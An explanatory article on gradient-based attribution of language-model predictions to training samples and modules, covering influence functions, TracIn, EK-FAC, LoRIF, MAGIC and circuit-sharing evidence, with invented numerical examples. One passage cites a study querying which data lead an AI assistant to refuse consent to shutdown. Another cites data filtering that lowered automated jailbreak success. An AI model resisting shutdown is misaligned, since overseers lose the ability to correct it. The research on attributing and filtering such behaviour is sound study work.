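# Gradient-based attribution to training samples and model modules, and what gradient similarity says about shared mechanisms

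## What gradients are used to attribute, and what a shared mechanism is

Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives to explain a neural network's output. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them in small steps, each following the slope of an error measure. Anyone with the finished network can compute such slopes again. Researchers use them to estimate which training samples contributed to a prediction and which internal parts of the network it depends on. Some also use them, more speculatively, to judge whether two predictions come from the same internal computation. Most of this work concerns language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word).

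### Loss, gradient, dot product and cosine

The *loss* measures the model's error on one example as a single number. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, about 2.3 when it is 0.1, and zero when it is 1.

A model with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, can serve as an example, though real models have millions or billions. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂. Its loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target, and both parameters are currently 1. Example P has inputs (2, 1) and target 5. The model outputs 3, so the loss is 2. Raising *a* slightly would lower this loss at a rate of 4 per unit, and raising *b* would lower it at a rate of 2. The *per-example gradient* of P is the list of these slopes, (−4, −2), which are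 negative because the loss falls. Example Q has inputs (1, 2) and target 4. The model again outputs 3, so the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, −2).

To get the *dot product* of the two gradients, multiply them entry by entry and add: (−4)(−1) + (−2)(−2) = 8. The number has a practical meaning. A training step on P moves the parameters against P's gradient, by a small multiple of it that practitioners call the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, *a* goes to 1.04 and *b* to 1.02. Nobody has trained on Q, yet the model's output on Q rises from 3 to 3.08 and the loss there falls from 0.5 to 0.4232. In general, and to first order:

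change in loss on Q ≈ −(learning rate) × (gradient of P · gradient of Q)

The formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.08, but it actually falls by 0.0768. The difference comes from the curvature of the loss, which the formula treats as linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive the same relation for a training sample and a test sample. A step on the training sample lowers the loss on the test sample if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative.

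The *cosine* is the dot product after scaling both gradients to length one, so it always lies between −1 and 1. P's gradient has length √20 and Q's has length √5. The product of these lengths is 10, so the cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. The table adds a few more invented examples for the same model.

| Example | Inputs | Target | Output | Gradient | Dot product with P | Cosine with P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
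| P | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | (−4, −2) | 20 | 1 |
| Q | (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | (−1, −2) | 8 | 0.8 |
| Q with a distant target | (1, 2) | 13 | 3 | (−10, −20) | 80 | 0.8 |
| R | (1, −2) | 0 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| S | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | (4, 2) | −20 | −1 |

Moving Q's target further away multiplies the dot product by ten but does not change the cosine, because the larger error lengthens the gradient without changing its direction. Both quantities are used as attribution scores. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classifies them as GradDot and GradCos.

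S has the same inputs as P, and the model does exactly the same arithmetic on them. Only the target differs, and that alone changes the cosine from 1 to −1. A gradient of the loss depends on both what the model computes and the target it is trained toward. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, therefore use the gradient of the output. They count two inputs as similar to the extent that a parameter change designed to move the output for one would also move the output for the other. By that measure P and S have a cosine of 1. They object to using the loss because it brings in the training criterion, and because with noisy labels the error remaining at the end of training points in random directions. Most attribution methods still use the loss.

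### Modules, mechanisms and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built largely from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head mainly moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP block transforms the information at a single position. A *module* is an attention head, an MLP block, or a single neuron inside an MLP block. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is small, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Heads and blocks add their outputs, called activations, to a running sum called the residual stream, and later heads and blocks take their input from it.

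A *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces a prediction, carried out by particular modules in a particular way. A mechanism is commonly described as a *circuit*, a graph whose nodes are some of the modules, or finer units within them, and whose arrows show how information flows between them.

The same output can come from different mechanisms, which is the reason Charpiat and colleagues give for not measuring similarity by comparing outputs. For example, two hypothetical language models might both continue "3, 4, 5" with "6". In the counting model, an attention head copies the value of the last number to the final position and an MLP block adds one to it. In the memorising model, an attention head collects the whole string and an MLP block holds an entry that pairs this string with "6". If "13, 14, 15" did not occur in training, the counting model still gives "16", but the memorising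 model has no entry for it.

The circuits of the two models also look alike. Each has one head, one MLP block and an arrow from the head to the MLP block. The models differ in what these modules do, which a drawing at this level doesn't show.

### Provenance, localisation and similarity

People who ask where a prediction comes from may mean one of several questions. *Provenance* is whether the prediction would be different if a certain training sample had been absent. *Localisation* is which modules of the finished model the prediction depends on. *Mechanistic similarity* is whether the model produces two predictions by the same computation. Zhang and colleagues distinguish data attribution, which addresses provenance, from component attribution, which addresses localisation. Alongside these they consider feature attribution, which scores parts of the input. All three assign scores for one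 given output. None by itself compares two outputs, and it is easy to mistake one kind of result for another.

The direct test of provenance is retraining. In its simplest form, leave-one-out, researchers train one model on the full data and another without one sample, then compare the two. Suppose the line "3, 4, 5, 6" occurred once in the training data of both invented models, and the counting model's data also contained thousands of other counting lines. If both were retrained without that line, the counting model would still output "6" and the memorising model would not.

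Retraining a model without one line distinguishes rule from memory only by luck. If the memorising model's data held fifty copies of the line, removing one would change nothing, as with the counting model, and the difference would appear only if all fifty were removed together. Conversely, a counting model trained on barely enough sequences to learn the rule might not learn it if one more line were removed, so a single sample could matter greatly to a prediction the model made by rule. Barez and colleagues also list the variation between training runs, from causes such as the order of the data, among the unsolved difficulties of data attribution, so one retrained model is weak evidence.

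The corresponding test for localisation is *ablation*, which removes or overwrites a module's output, leaving the parameters unchanged, and measures the effect. What the result means depends on what replaces the output. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied the real counterpart of the "3, 4, 5" case in GPT-2 Small, using prompts that contained rising numerals, number words or months. They replaced activations with averages from corrupted prompts, in which "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". These averages preserve the information that numbers are present but not that they are in order. They measured performance as the margin by which the model scored the correct next member above a repetition of the last one, relative to the intact circuit or model.

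Ablating head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1) cut that margin by 35% for numerals, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Ablating head 4.4 or head 7.11 cut it by between 33% and 73% across the three kinds of sequence, and ablating the MLP block in layer 9 cut it by more than 90%.

The ablations alone do not establish that GPT-2 Small continues numerals and months by the same mechanism. In the invented models, ablating the MLP block destroys the answer "6" whether the block adds one or looks up a string. Lan and colleagues also have evidence about what the modules do. Head 4.4 links months that are in order and does not link numerals that are out of order, and for most prompts of every kind, the right answer becomes the model's leading candidate only after the MLP block in layer 9. This evidence supports a shared procedure much better than a list of shared modules does.

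In a larger comparison, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) showed how little such a list can prove. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. They then applied the usual test of *necessity*, which is whether performance drops when the circuit is removed (the companion criterion, *sufficiency*, is that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). Removing any modules weakens a network somewhat, so they compared each circuit with a random set of modules of the same number and type. Most circuits of heads and MLP blocks passed. But with one of their two methods for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits, and with the other method by 5.4 points more. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 modules, 14 of them MLP blocks,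 belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, so finding these modules in two tasks' circuits is weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

Smaller units distinguish tasks better, but they don't describe any one task as a whole. With circuits made of single neurons, the gap rose to between 27 and 29 points. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples covered only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

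Li and Subramani direct this criticism at earlier studies of shared circuits, including the one by Lan and colleagues. I think dismissing the sequence result would go too far, given the evidence about what the heads do, but the criticism is relevant to one of that result's extensions.

The criticism doesn't refute the sequence result, because there is evidence about what the heads do, but it does apply to one extension of it. Lan and colleagues ablated the sets of heads that serve sequence continuation in Llama-2-7B, a larger model. This ruined at least 96% of simple sequences and at least 98% of two-digit additions, compared with 3% and 33% when random heads were ablated. They take this to suggest that counting and addition share circuits. Another possible explanation is that almost any task involving numbers needs these heads.

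Evidence that two predictions share a mechanism has to come from intervening on both, preferably in ways that should produce a specific new answer and not just a failure. A third invented model has memorised "3, 4, 5, 6" because the line was so common, but it counts everywhere else. Its MLP block both stores the memorised entry and adds one, so ablating the block ruins the predictions after both "3, 4, 5" and "13, 14, 15". If we instead leave the block in place and change the value that the attention head copies from the last number to 8, the model answers "9" after "13, 14, 15" but still answers "6" after "3, 4, 5", because the stored entry depends on the string and not on the copied value. A model that counted in both cases would answer "9" both times.

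Real models may not separate rule and memory so neatly. *Reason to Rote* (2025) starts from the observation that a language model can memorise the false equation "42+58=137" and still answer "87+19=106" correctly. Causal interventions showed that the memorised errors were spread over several input tokens and intermediate results, rather than stored in a simple table from inputs to wrong answers. In four-digit addition, neurons in the higher layers shifted their activity slightly to fit the errors. A correct sum and a memorised false one may therefore share much of their computation, which makes similarity a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues caution that any analysis based on interventions can find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

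Retraining once for every sample, or running the model once for every ablated module, soon takes too much compute, so gradients are used to estimate the results instead. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a sample by weighting the gradient dot product by the inverse curvature of the training loss. Gradients with respect to a module's output estimate the effect of overwriting that output. Either estimate can be checked by running the experiment it approximates. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed gradient similarity as a proxy for a shared mechanism, on the intuition that two predictions that use the same module will have similar gradients for its parameters. The third invented model uses the same MLP block for both of its predictions.

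## Scoring training samples by their gradients

To find the training samples behind a prediction, a researcher chooses the behaviour to explain, then computes its gradient and the gradient of each candidate sample. The researcher combines each sample's gradient with the behaviour's into a score and ranks the samples by score. The methods in use share these steps but combine the gradients differently, which can change which sample ranks first.

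### From a behaviour to a ranked list

The behaviour has to be expressed as a single number that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the loss on a test example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the log-probability of a chosen completion after a chosen prompt, in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one query, the prompt is a request for an AI assistant to consent to a shutdown, and the completion is a refusal. The log-probability is a sum over the completion's tokens, so a training sample can score highly just by making the completion's common words more likely. For studying the refusal itself, it would be better to measure only the tokens that express it.

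Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes all the slopes by working backwards from the output, gives the behaviour's gradient in one pass, but each training sample needs its own pass. Grosse and colleagues estimate that running these passes over a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, which means millions of dollars. The passes would have to be repeated for every new query unless several queries shared them.

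A sample's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its score splits into one part per token. This helps a reader find the relevant phrase in a long document, but Grosse and colleagues give two warnings. The part for predicting a token appears at the token before it. The gradient at one token also carries information from the whole sequence, so the token with the largest part is not always the one whose removal would matter most.

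### One training step, and a sum over many

With learning rate η, a training step on one sample moves the parameters by −η times the sample's gradient. A small movement changes the test loss, to first order, by the dot product of the test gradient and that movement. The dot product of the two gradients is therefore the predicted fall in test loss per unit of learning rate. This derivation assumes only that the step is small, so it applies whether or not training has converged. But the result holds only at the parameters used to compute the gradients, and a sample usually takes part in many steps at different parameter settings.

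Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which adds up a sample's effects over the whole of training. In the ideal version, the researcher records how far the test loss falls at each step that uses the sample, and sums these falls. If every step uses a single sample, the totals for all samples add up exactly to the fall in test loss from the start of training to the end. Nobody can make such a record for a test example chosen afterwards. The practical version replaces each recorded fall with the first-order estimate, and computes it only at checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

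TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of η × (test gradient · sample gradient)

When a step uses a batch of *b* samples, each sample gets 1/*b* of its own dot product. Garima and colleagues call samples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

The invented two-parameter model with examples P and Q shows why early checkpoints matter. At *a* = *b* = 1, the dot product of their gradients was 8. Training on both examples leads towards *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, which fits them perfectly, passing close to *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 1.2. At that point the model outputs 4.8 for P, whose target is 5, and 4.2 for Q, whose target is 4. The gradients are (−0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), and their dot product is −0.16, so P looks like an opponent of Q if only this late checkpoint is used. With η = 0.01, the sum over both checkpoints is 0.08 − 0.0016 = 0.0784, which correctly makes P a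 proponent.

Garima and colleagues tested the approximations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the first-order estimate of the change in loss at each training step correlated at 0.978 with the actual change. A single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the final one did. In a classifier of everyday images, the 30th checkpoint flagged more mislabelled deer and frogs and the 150th flagged more mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from stretches where the loss falls steadily, since gradients after convergence are tiny.

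The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) criticises the ideal version for assuming an unrealistic training procedure, with one sample per step and plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the plain dot product no longer describes the actual update. Garima and colleagues accept that the derivation needs adjusting for other optimisers, but they expect the sum over checkpoints to keep its form.

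A separate problem is that a sample the model gets wrong has a large loss and usually a long gradient, so it ranks at the top or bottom of the list for many unrelated test examples. Garima and colleagues removed misclassified samples from some of their lists for this reason, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier criticism that outliers with large gradients receive too much influence. The cosine avoids this problem by ignoring length, but it also loses useful information, because length partly reflects how much the model still has to learn from a sample. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to tell ones from sevens. When they dropped the factor for how badly the model fits each training image, the scores exaggerated the influence of many images that should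 have had almost none.

### The influence function

The dot product predicts the effect of one training step. To estimate the effect of removing a sample and retraining to the end, Koh and Liang adapted the influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s and 1980s.

Let the training loss be the average loss over all *n* samples, and let the trained parameters be its minimum, where its slope is zero. Now give one sample a small additional weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, to a point where the total slope is zero again. Two terms make up that slope. The training loss contributes approximately HΔ, where H is the curvature matrix, because curvature is the rate at which slope changes with position. The additional weight contributes ε times the sample's gradient. Setting the sum to zero gives

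Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × (sample gradient)

and multiplying by the test gradient gives

change in test loss ≈ −ε × (test gradient · H⁻¹ × sample gradient)

The quantity in brackets is the influence score, signed so that helpful samples have positive scores. Removing the sample corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, so the predicted rise in test loss is the score divided by *n*.

Accounting for curvature can reverse the ranking of two training samples. In an invented example, a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first, 0.1 along the second and no interaction between them. The test gradient is (1, 1), sample A's gradient is (2, 0) and sample B's is (0, 1). A has the larger dot product with the test gradient, 2 against 1, and the two samples tie on cosine similarity at 0.71. Applying the inverse curvature divides each parameter's contribution to the dot product by that parameter's curvature, so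 A scores 2/10 = 0.2 and B scores 1/0.1 = 10.

The order reverses because the two samples' gradients point in different directions, which the rest of the training data constrain to different degrees. Koh and Liang call this constraint "resistance". Many samples constrain the first parameter, so A's gradient shifts the minimum very little, while few constrain the second, so even a small gradient along it shifts the minimum a lot.

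Curvature can also change the sign of a score. Pixel values are never negative, so in the classifier of ones and sevens, the dot product marks every training image of the same digit as helpful and every image of the other digit as harmful. With the inverse curvature included, many images of the same digit turned out to be harmful.

### Unconverged models and damping

The derivation makes two strong assumptions. The first is that training has converged, so the slope of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters. The second is that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Otherwise, H may have no inverse and there may be no single new minimum. Large language models satisfy neither condition. Grosse and colleagues explain that these models have so many parameters that many settings fit the data equally well, and that developers stop training early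 to save money and avoid overfitting.

In the invented example, a second curvature of zero would make B's score infinite. A curvature of −0.1, which can occur away from a minimum, would change the score from 10 to −10. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If some curvatures are negative, λ has to exceed the size of the most negative one. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 on a small image classifier that had not converged.

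| Score | A, gradient (2, 0) | B, gradient (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Inverse curvature, no damping | 0.2 | 10 |
| Damping of 0.1 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Damping of 1 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Damping of 100 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

A damping of λ = 0.1 halves B's score and leaves A's almost unchanged, because 0.1 equals the curvature in B's direction but is much smaller than the curvature in A's. When λ exceeds 9.8, A scores higher than B. With very heavy damping, the curvature has little effect and the scores approach the dot product divided by λ. The value of λ therefore determines which of the two kinds of score the result resembles, even when a researcher sets it only to keep the arithmetic stable.

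With damping, the formula no longer describes retraining. Grosse and colleagues instead interpret it as the proximal Bregman response, a concept from earlier work. This describes what happens when one lowers the loss on a sample while penalizing changes to the parameters and to the model's outputs on the training data. The response is well defined even for a model that has not converged. It corresponds to the Gauss-Newton curvature, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and so is never negative.

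These scores measure a sample's local effect on the trained model, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss the formation of complex circuits and wholesale reorganisations of the model's representations. A high score may therefore be good evidence that a sample would now strengthen the prediction, but it is poor evidence that the sample caused a mechanism to form.

### Between one step and convergence

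The dot product estimates a sample's effect over a single training step, and the influence function estimates it once training has converged. *Unrolling* covers the training in between by following the sample's effect through later steps, which partly undo it.

Suppose training continues with a learning rate of 0.01 and slightly more weight on one sample at every step. In a direction with curvature *c*, each step multiplies the accumulated displacement by 1 − 0.01*c*, then adds the sample's new contribution. After *T* steps, the score is the dot product in that direction times (1 − (1 − 0.01*c*)ᵀ)/*c*.

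| Steps | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 6.3 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 10 |

A single training step gives the same two-to-one ratio as the dot products, and training indefinitely gives the same result as the influence function. A ranks higher through step 16, and B ranks higher from step 17 on. Both rankings are correct, but for different amounts of training.

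In a real network the curvature changes during training, and an exact calculation would have to replay every step. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes SOURCE (Juhan Bae and three co-authors, 2024) as an approximate form of unrolling that connects unrolling with the implicit differentiation behind influence functions. The paper notes that methods of this type can detect effects that are not apparent from the final checkpoint, but need the training history or an approximation to it.

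### Making the computation affordable

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, it has about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing the product of the inverse curvature and the test gradient iteratively. This requires only products of the curvature matrix with a vector, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient. Computing the product with the test gradient first also saves work, because the result can be reused for every sample. In the invented example, the inverse curvature turns the test gradient (1, 1) into (0.1, 10) once, and each sample then needs only a dot product. In large networks, however, the iteration often takes thousands of steps per query.

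Grosse and colleagues replaced the iteration with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an easily inverted approximation to the Gauss-Newton curvature. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, giving each its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, the weight gradient at one token is the product of two lists: the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC treats these lists as statistically independent, so it needs only one matrix for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output slopes do. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while these two have a million each.

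EK-FAC then corrects the eigenvalues, which give the amount of curvature along each direction. It combines the principal directions of the two small matrices and measures how much the gradients vary along each combined direction. The directions themselves remain approximate. Damping adds λ to each measured amount. Grosse and colleagues fitted EK-FAC once per model, and only for the parameters of the MLP blocks.

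The remaining step is to compute the samples' own gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried a keyword filter, which kept the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. The filter is fast, but it discards samples that resemble the query only in meaning and not in wording, which may be the most interesting ones. Alternatively, they computed each sample's gradient once and multiplied it by many queries at the same time. Hundreds of queries fit in memory when compressed, and the compression barely changes the scores.

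Other methods store the samples' gradients in compressed form, so later queries don't require another pass over the training data. TRAK, from 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces millions of numbers to a much shorter list. This projection preserves dot products on average, and by shortening the gradients it also makes the curvature matrix smaller. TRAK also averages over several separately trained models, which requires retraining.

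The random matrix can be enormous. One layer type in GPT-2 Small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. A single random matrix that compresses its gradient to 36,864 numbers would need 87 billion entries. LoGra, from 2024, instead uses two separate matrices, one projecting the input side to 96 numbers and the other projecting the output side to 384. Together they have about 1.25 million entries, and the result is a 96 by 384 grid, which also contains 36,864 numbers.

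Even this takes a lot of storage for a large training set, and Li and colleagues found that 96% of LoGra's query time went to loading gradients from disk. Because a gradient grid often has a simple structure, their method, LoRIF, approximates it by the product of one list of 96 numbers and one of 384. It therefore stores 480 numbers where LoGra stores 36,864. The approximation loses detail, but Li and colleagues found it worthwhile to use the saved space for a larger projection.

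LoRIF also simplifies the curvature by keeping only the strongest directions and using damping alone for the rest. The score is then the dot product divided by λ, minus a correction for the strong directions. In the invented example with a damping of 0.1, keeping only the first direction leaves A's score at 0.20 but raises B's from 5 to 10, because the formula no longer includes the slight curvature in B's direction. If no directions are kept, the score is the dot product divided by λ.

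Li and colleagues compared the computing resources required on GPT-2 Small, using about 233,000 training passages from Wikipedia and 487 queries. The reported times exclude the initial pass that builds the store.

| Method | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, larger projection | 574.9 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoGra, smaller projection | 143.7 GiB | 56 seconds |
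| LoRIF, most compressed gradients | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds |

EK-FAC recomputes every sample's gradient, which is why it took 20 hours, but its scores agreed most closely with the results of retraining. At this setting, LoRIF came close to LoGra with the smaller projection. Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

### Further training as a common measure

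*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where someone has a finished model but not its checkpoints or training procedure. They can't go back to see what a sample contributed, so Wei and colleagues propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the sample. Their standard for this sensitivity is *further training*. One continues training from the final parameters, once on the full data and once without the sample, and compares the test outputs. The comparison cancels the changes that further training causes anyway in a model that has not converged. Averaging over many random orders of the data reduces the noise.

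Both kinds of score can be derived as approximations to this measure. Suppose we approximate the training loss around the final parameters by its slope alone, and add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the parameter change. The best change on the full data is then −1/λ times the total gradient. Leaving out a sample removes its gradient from the total, so the two changes differ by 1/λ times that gradient, and the test losses differ by 1/λ times the dot product of that gradient and the test gradient. If the approximation also includes curvature, the same reasoning gives the damped influence function. Neither result requires a convex loss or a converged model, but without convergence the influence function has an extra term, which existing methods ignore.

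Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets. Four were tables covering concrete strength, the energy efficiency of buildings, credit applications from the company FICO, and incomes from a census survey. The other two were the image collection CIFAR-10 and SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. The models were small networks for the tables, an image classifier for CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT for SST-2. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training samples one at a time, repeated the further training with 100 random orders, and compared the resulting effects with each method's scores.

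The dot product matched the effects of further training well at first, especially on the tabular datasets, but less well as that training continued. The cosine behaved similarly but was generally somewhat worse. Iterative influence functions held steady or improved with more training, but they never matched as well as the dot product at its best. EK-FAC did as well as or better than one of the iterative methods on the income, image and sentence datasets, and worse on the other three tabular datasets. TRAK with a single model did poorly. DataInf, which simplifies the inverse curvature by swapping the order of averaging and inversion, gave nearly the same scores as the dot product.

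The calculation with A and B explains part of this pattern, since the dot product is accurate for the first steps and becomes inaccurate as curvature accumulates. It also suggests that the influence function should eventually be more accurate, but in the training that Wei and colleagues ran, it never reached the dot product's early level. This may be because real losses are not quadratic and the methods only approximate the curvature. Damping may also have contributed, because Wei and colleagues set it to 0.01 for the iterative methods and noticed that larger values improved the match.

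Every method matched much less well on the images and sentences than on the tables. These datasets are closest to the uses that matter for language models, so the good early results for the dot product only weakly support using it there. Sensitivity also differs from provenance. On the two regression tables, the scores had almost no correlation with the effect of leaving a sample out and retraining from scratch.

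### What speaks for each score

The dot product is suited to predicting how a little more training on a sample would change the loss. It needs only one model, with no checkpoints or damping, and is the easiest score to compute for a large dataset. The cosine is better for finding related material when a few samples with large gradients dominate every list of top-scoring samples. However, its value does not predict a change in loss, and Wei and colleagues point out that their derivation does not justify the normalisation.

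For someone with checkpoints, TracIn has an advantage when the data contain near copies. In the earlier case of fifty copies of one line, TracIn credits each copy for the steps that used it, whereas a method that estimates the effect of removing a single copy should give each a score near zero. Garima and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer their method. That makes sense if the aim is to explain how the model learned the line, but a developer deciding whether to delete a single copy needs the estimate of what removing it would do.

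Curvature matters most when the samples' gradients point in directions that the rest of the data constrain to very different degrees. EK-FAC gives the most careful estimate for a handful of queries, but for thousands of queries on the same training set, it is worth storing the gradients and using LoGra or LoRIF.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, argue that one can drop the curvature correction when only the ranking matters. They removed it from LoRIF, used only the last four transformer blocks, and processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. Their argument does not hold in general, because curvature reverses the ranking of A and B, but their results show more convincingly that the shortcut works as a filter. After they removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned best with unsafe responses, an automated jailbreak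 attack had a success rate up to 22% lower against models trained on the rest. To find which savings preserved quality, they varied the projection size, number of blocks, text length and model size, but not the curvature. It therefore remains unknown how much the shortcut's list differs from one that includes curvature.

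## Checking sample scores against retraining and against other attribution methods

An attribution score can be read as a prediction of how the test loss would change without a certain training sample. If the score implies a rise of 0.02, a researcher can delete the sample, retrain the model and measure the loss. Retraining takes a lot of compute and the results are noisy, so most checks use small models or test something easier than the effect of removal. Methods that do well on one kind of check often do badly on another.

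### Leave-one-out and the noise between runs

A sample's leave-one-out effect is defined here as the rise in test loss when training omits that sample. Measuring it for every sample takes one training run per sample, plus one on the full data. Variation between runs is an even bigger obstacle than the number of runs, because one sample among many thousands usually affects the test loss much less than the random choice of initial parameters and sample order does.

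Suppose, for example, that removing a sample raises the test loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we average *r* runs with the sample and *r* runs without it, the difference has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/*r*). Reducing this to 0.0005, half the effect, takes 20,000 runs of each kind.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of any attribution method into two terms. One is the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome over many runs, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variance of the outcome between runs, which is the same for every method because it does not come from the data. A score for a single sample can therefore at best predict an average, and the result from a single retrained model may differ from even a perfect prediction of that average. In their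 further-training experiments, Wei and colleagues found that gradient scores matched the measured effects better as they averaged over more random orders of the data, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 of the 100 orders.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many samples at once produces larger effects and tests many scores with each retrained model. The *linear datamodeling score*, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this approach. A researcher removes random subsets of the training data, retrains without each one, and records the change in loss on a test example. The predicted change for each subset is the sum of the removed samples' scores. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and real changes, usually averaged over many test examples. Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so it is 1 if both lists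 have the same order, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

In an invented example, samples A and B are near copies of each other, and C, D and E are unrelated. Each sample's score is its exact leave-one-out effect, which is 0.01 for A and for B, 0.20 for C, 0.10 for D and −0.05 for E.

| Removed | Predicted rise in loss | Rank | Real rise in loss | Rank | Squared rank difference |
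|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 2 | 1 |
| C and E | 0.15 | 2 | 0.17 | 3 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.11 | 3 | 0.12 | 4 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.02 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 9 |
| B and E | −0.04 | 5 | −0.03 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, and the Spearman formula for five items gives 1 − 6 × 12/(5 × 24) = 0.4. Without the row for A and B, the score would be 1. Every individual score is correct, but adding the scores gives the wrong total for the copies, because either one is dispensable only while the other remains.

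Removing small random subsets seldom exposes this failure. If 1% of the data is removed, the chance that both A and B are removed is about one in 10,000, compared with about one in four if half is removed. A high score on small removals therefore gives little reassurance to a developer who wants to delete all fifty copies of a line. Ranks also don't depend on scale, so a method could overstate every effect a hundredfold without lowering its score.

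The size of the subsets also determines how much the noise between runs matters. Suppose there are 50,000 samples whose effects add up exactly and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the noise is 0.05 as before. Even a method that knew every effect perfectly could reach only these correlations with the real outcomes:

| Share removed | Models averaged per subset | Highest possible correlation |
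|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.98 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why published scores from different protocols are not comparable. *TRAK* (2023) used the most lenient of these arrangements, training five models on each of 100 random subsets of half the data. It also averages its attribution scores over several models. Both steps average out differences between random seeds, which by definition the training data cannot explain.

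### How close the best methods come

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise instead of averaging over it. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, and delete a sample by setting its weight in the loss to zero, so the outcome depends only on the data. They call this *single-model* attribution because it concerns a sample's effect on one particular model rather than its average effect across models trained in the same way.

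In this setting, their method MAGIC computes the exact slope of the test loss with respect to each sample's weight. It starts from the test gradient at the final parameters and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it calculates how slightly more weight on each sample in the batch would have changed the final test loss through that step's update. It then converts the gradient into one for the parameters before that step and repeats the process for the preceding step. A sample's influence is the sum of its contributions over all steps. This is unrolling without the approximations, so in the earlier example of two samples in directions of high and low curvature, it would give the scores for the number of steps training actually ran, without assuming convergence.

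With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also accurately predicted the size of the changes caused by removing data, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, which were not designed to predict the outcome of one particular run. MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because a slope measured on the full dataset is less accurate for datasets that differ more from it.

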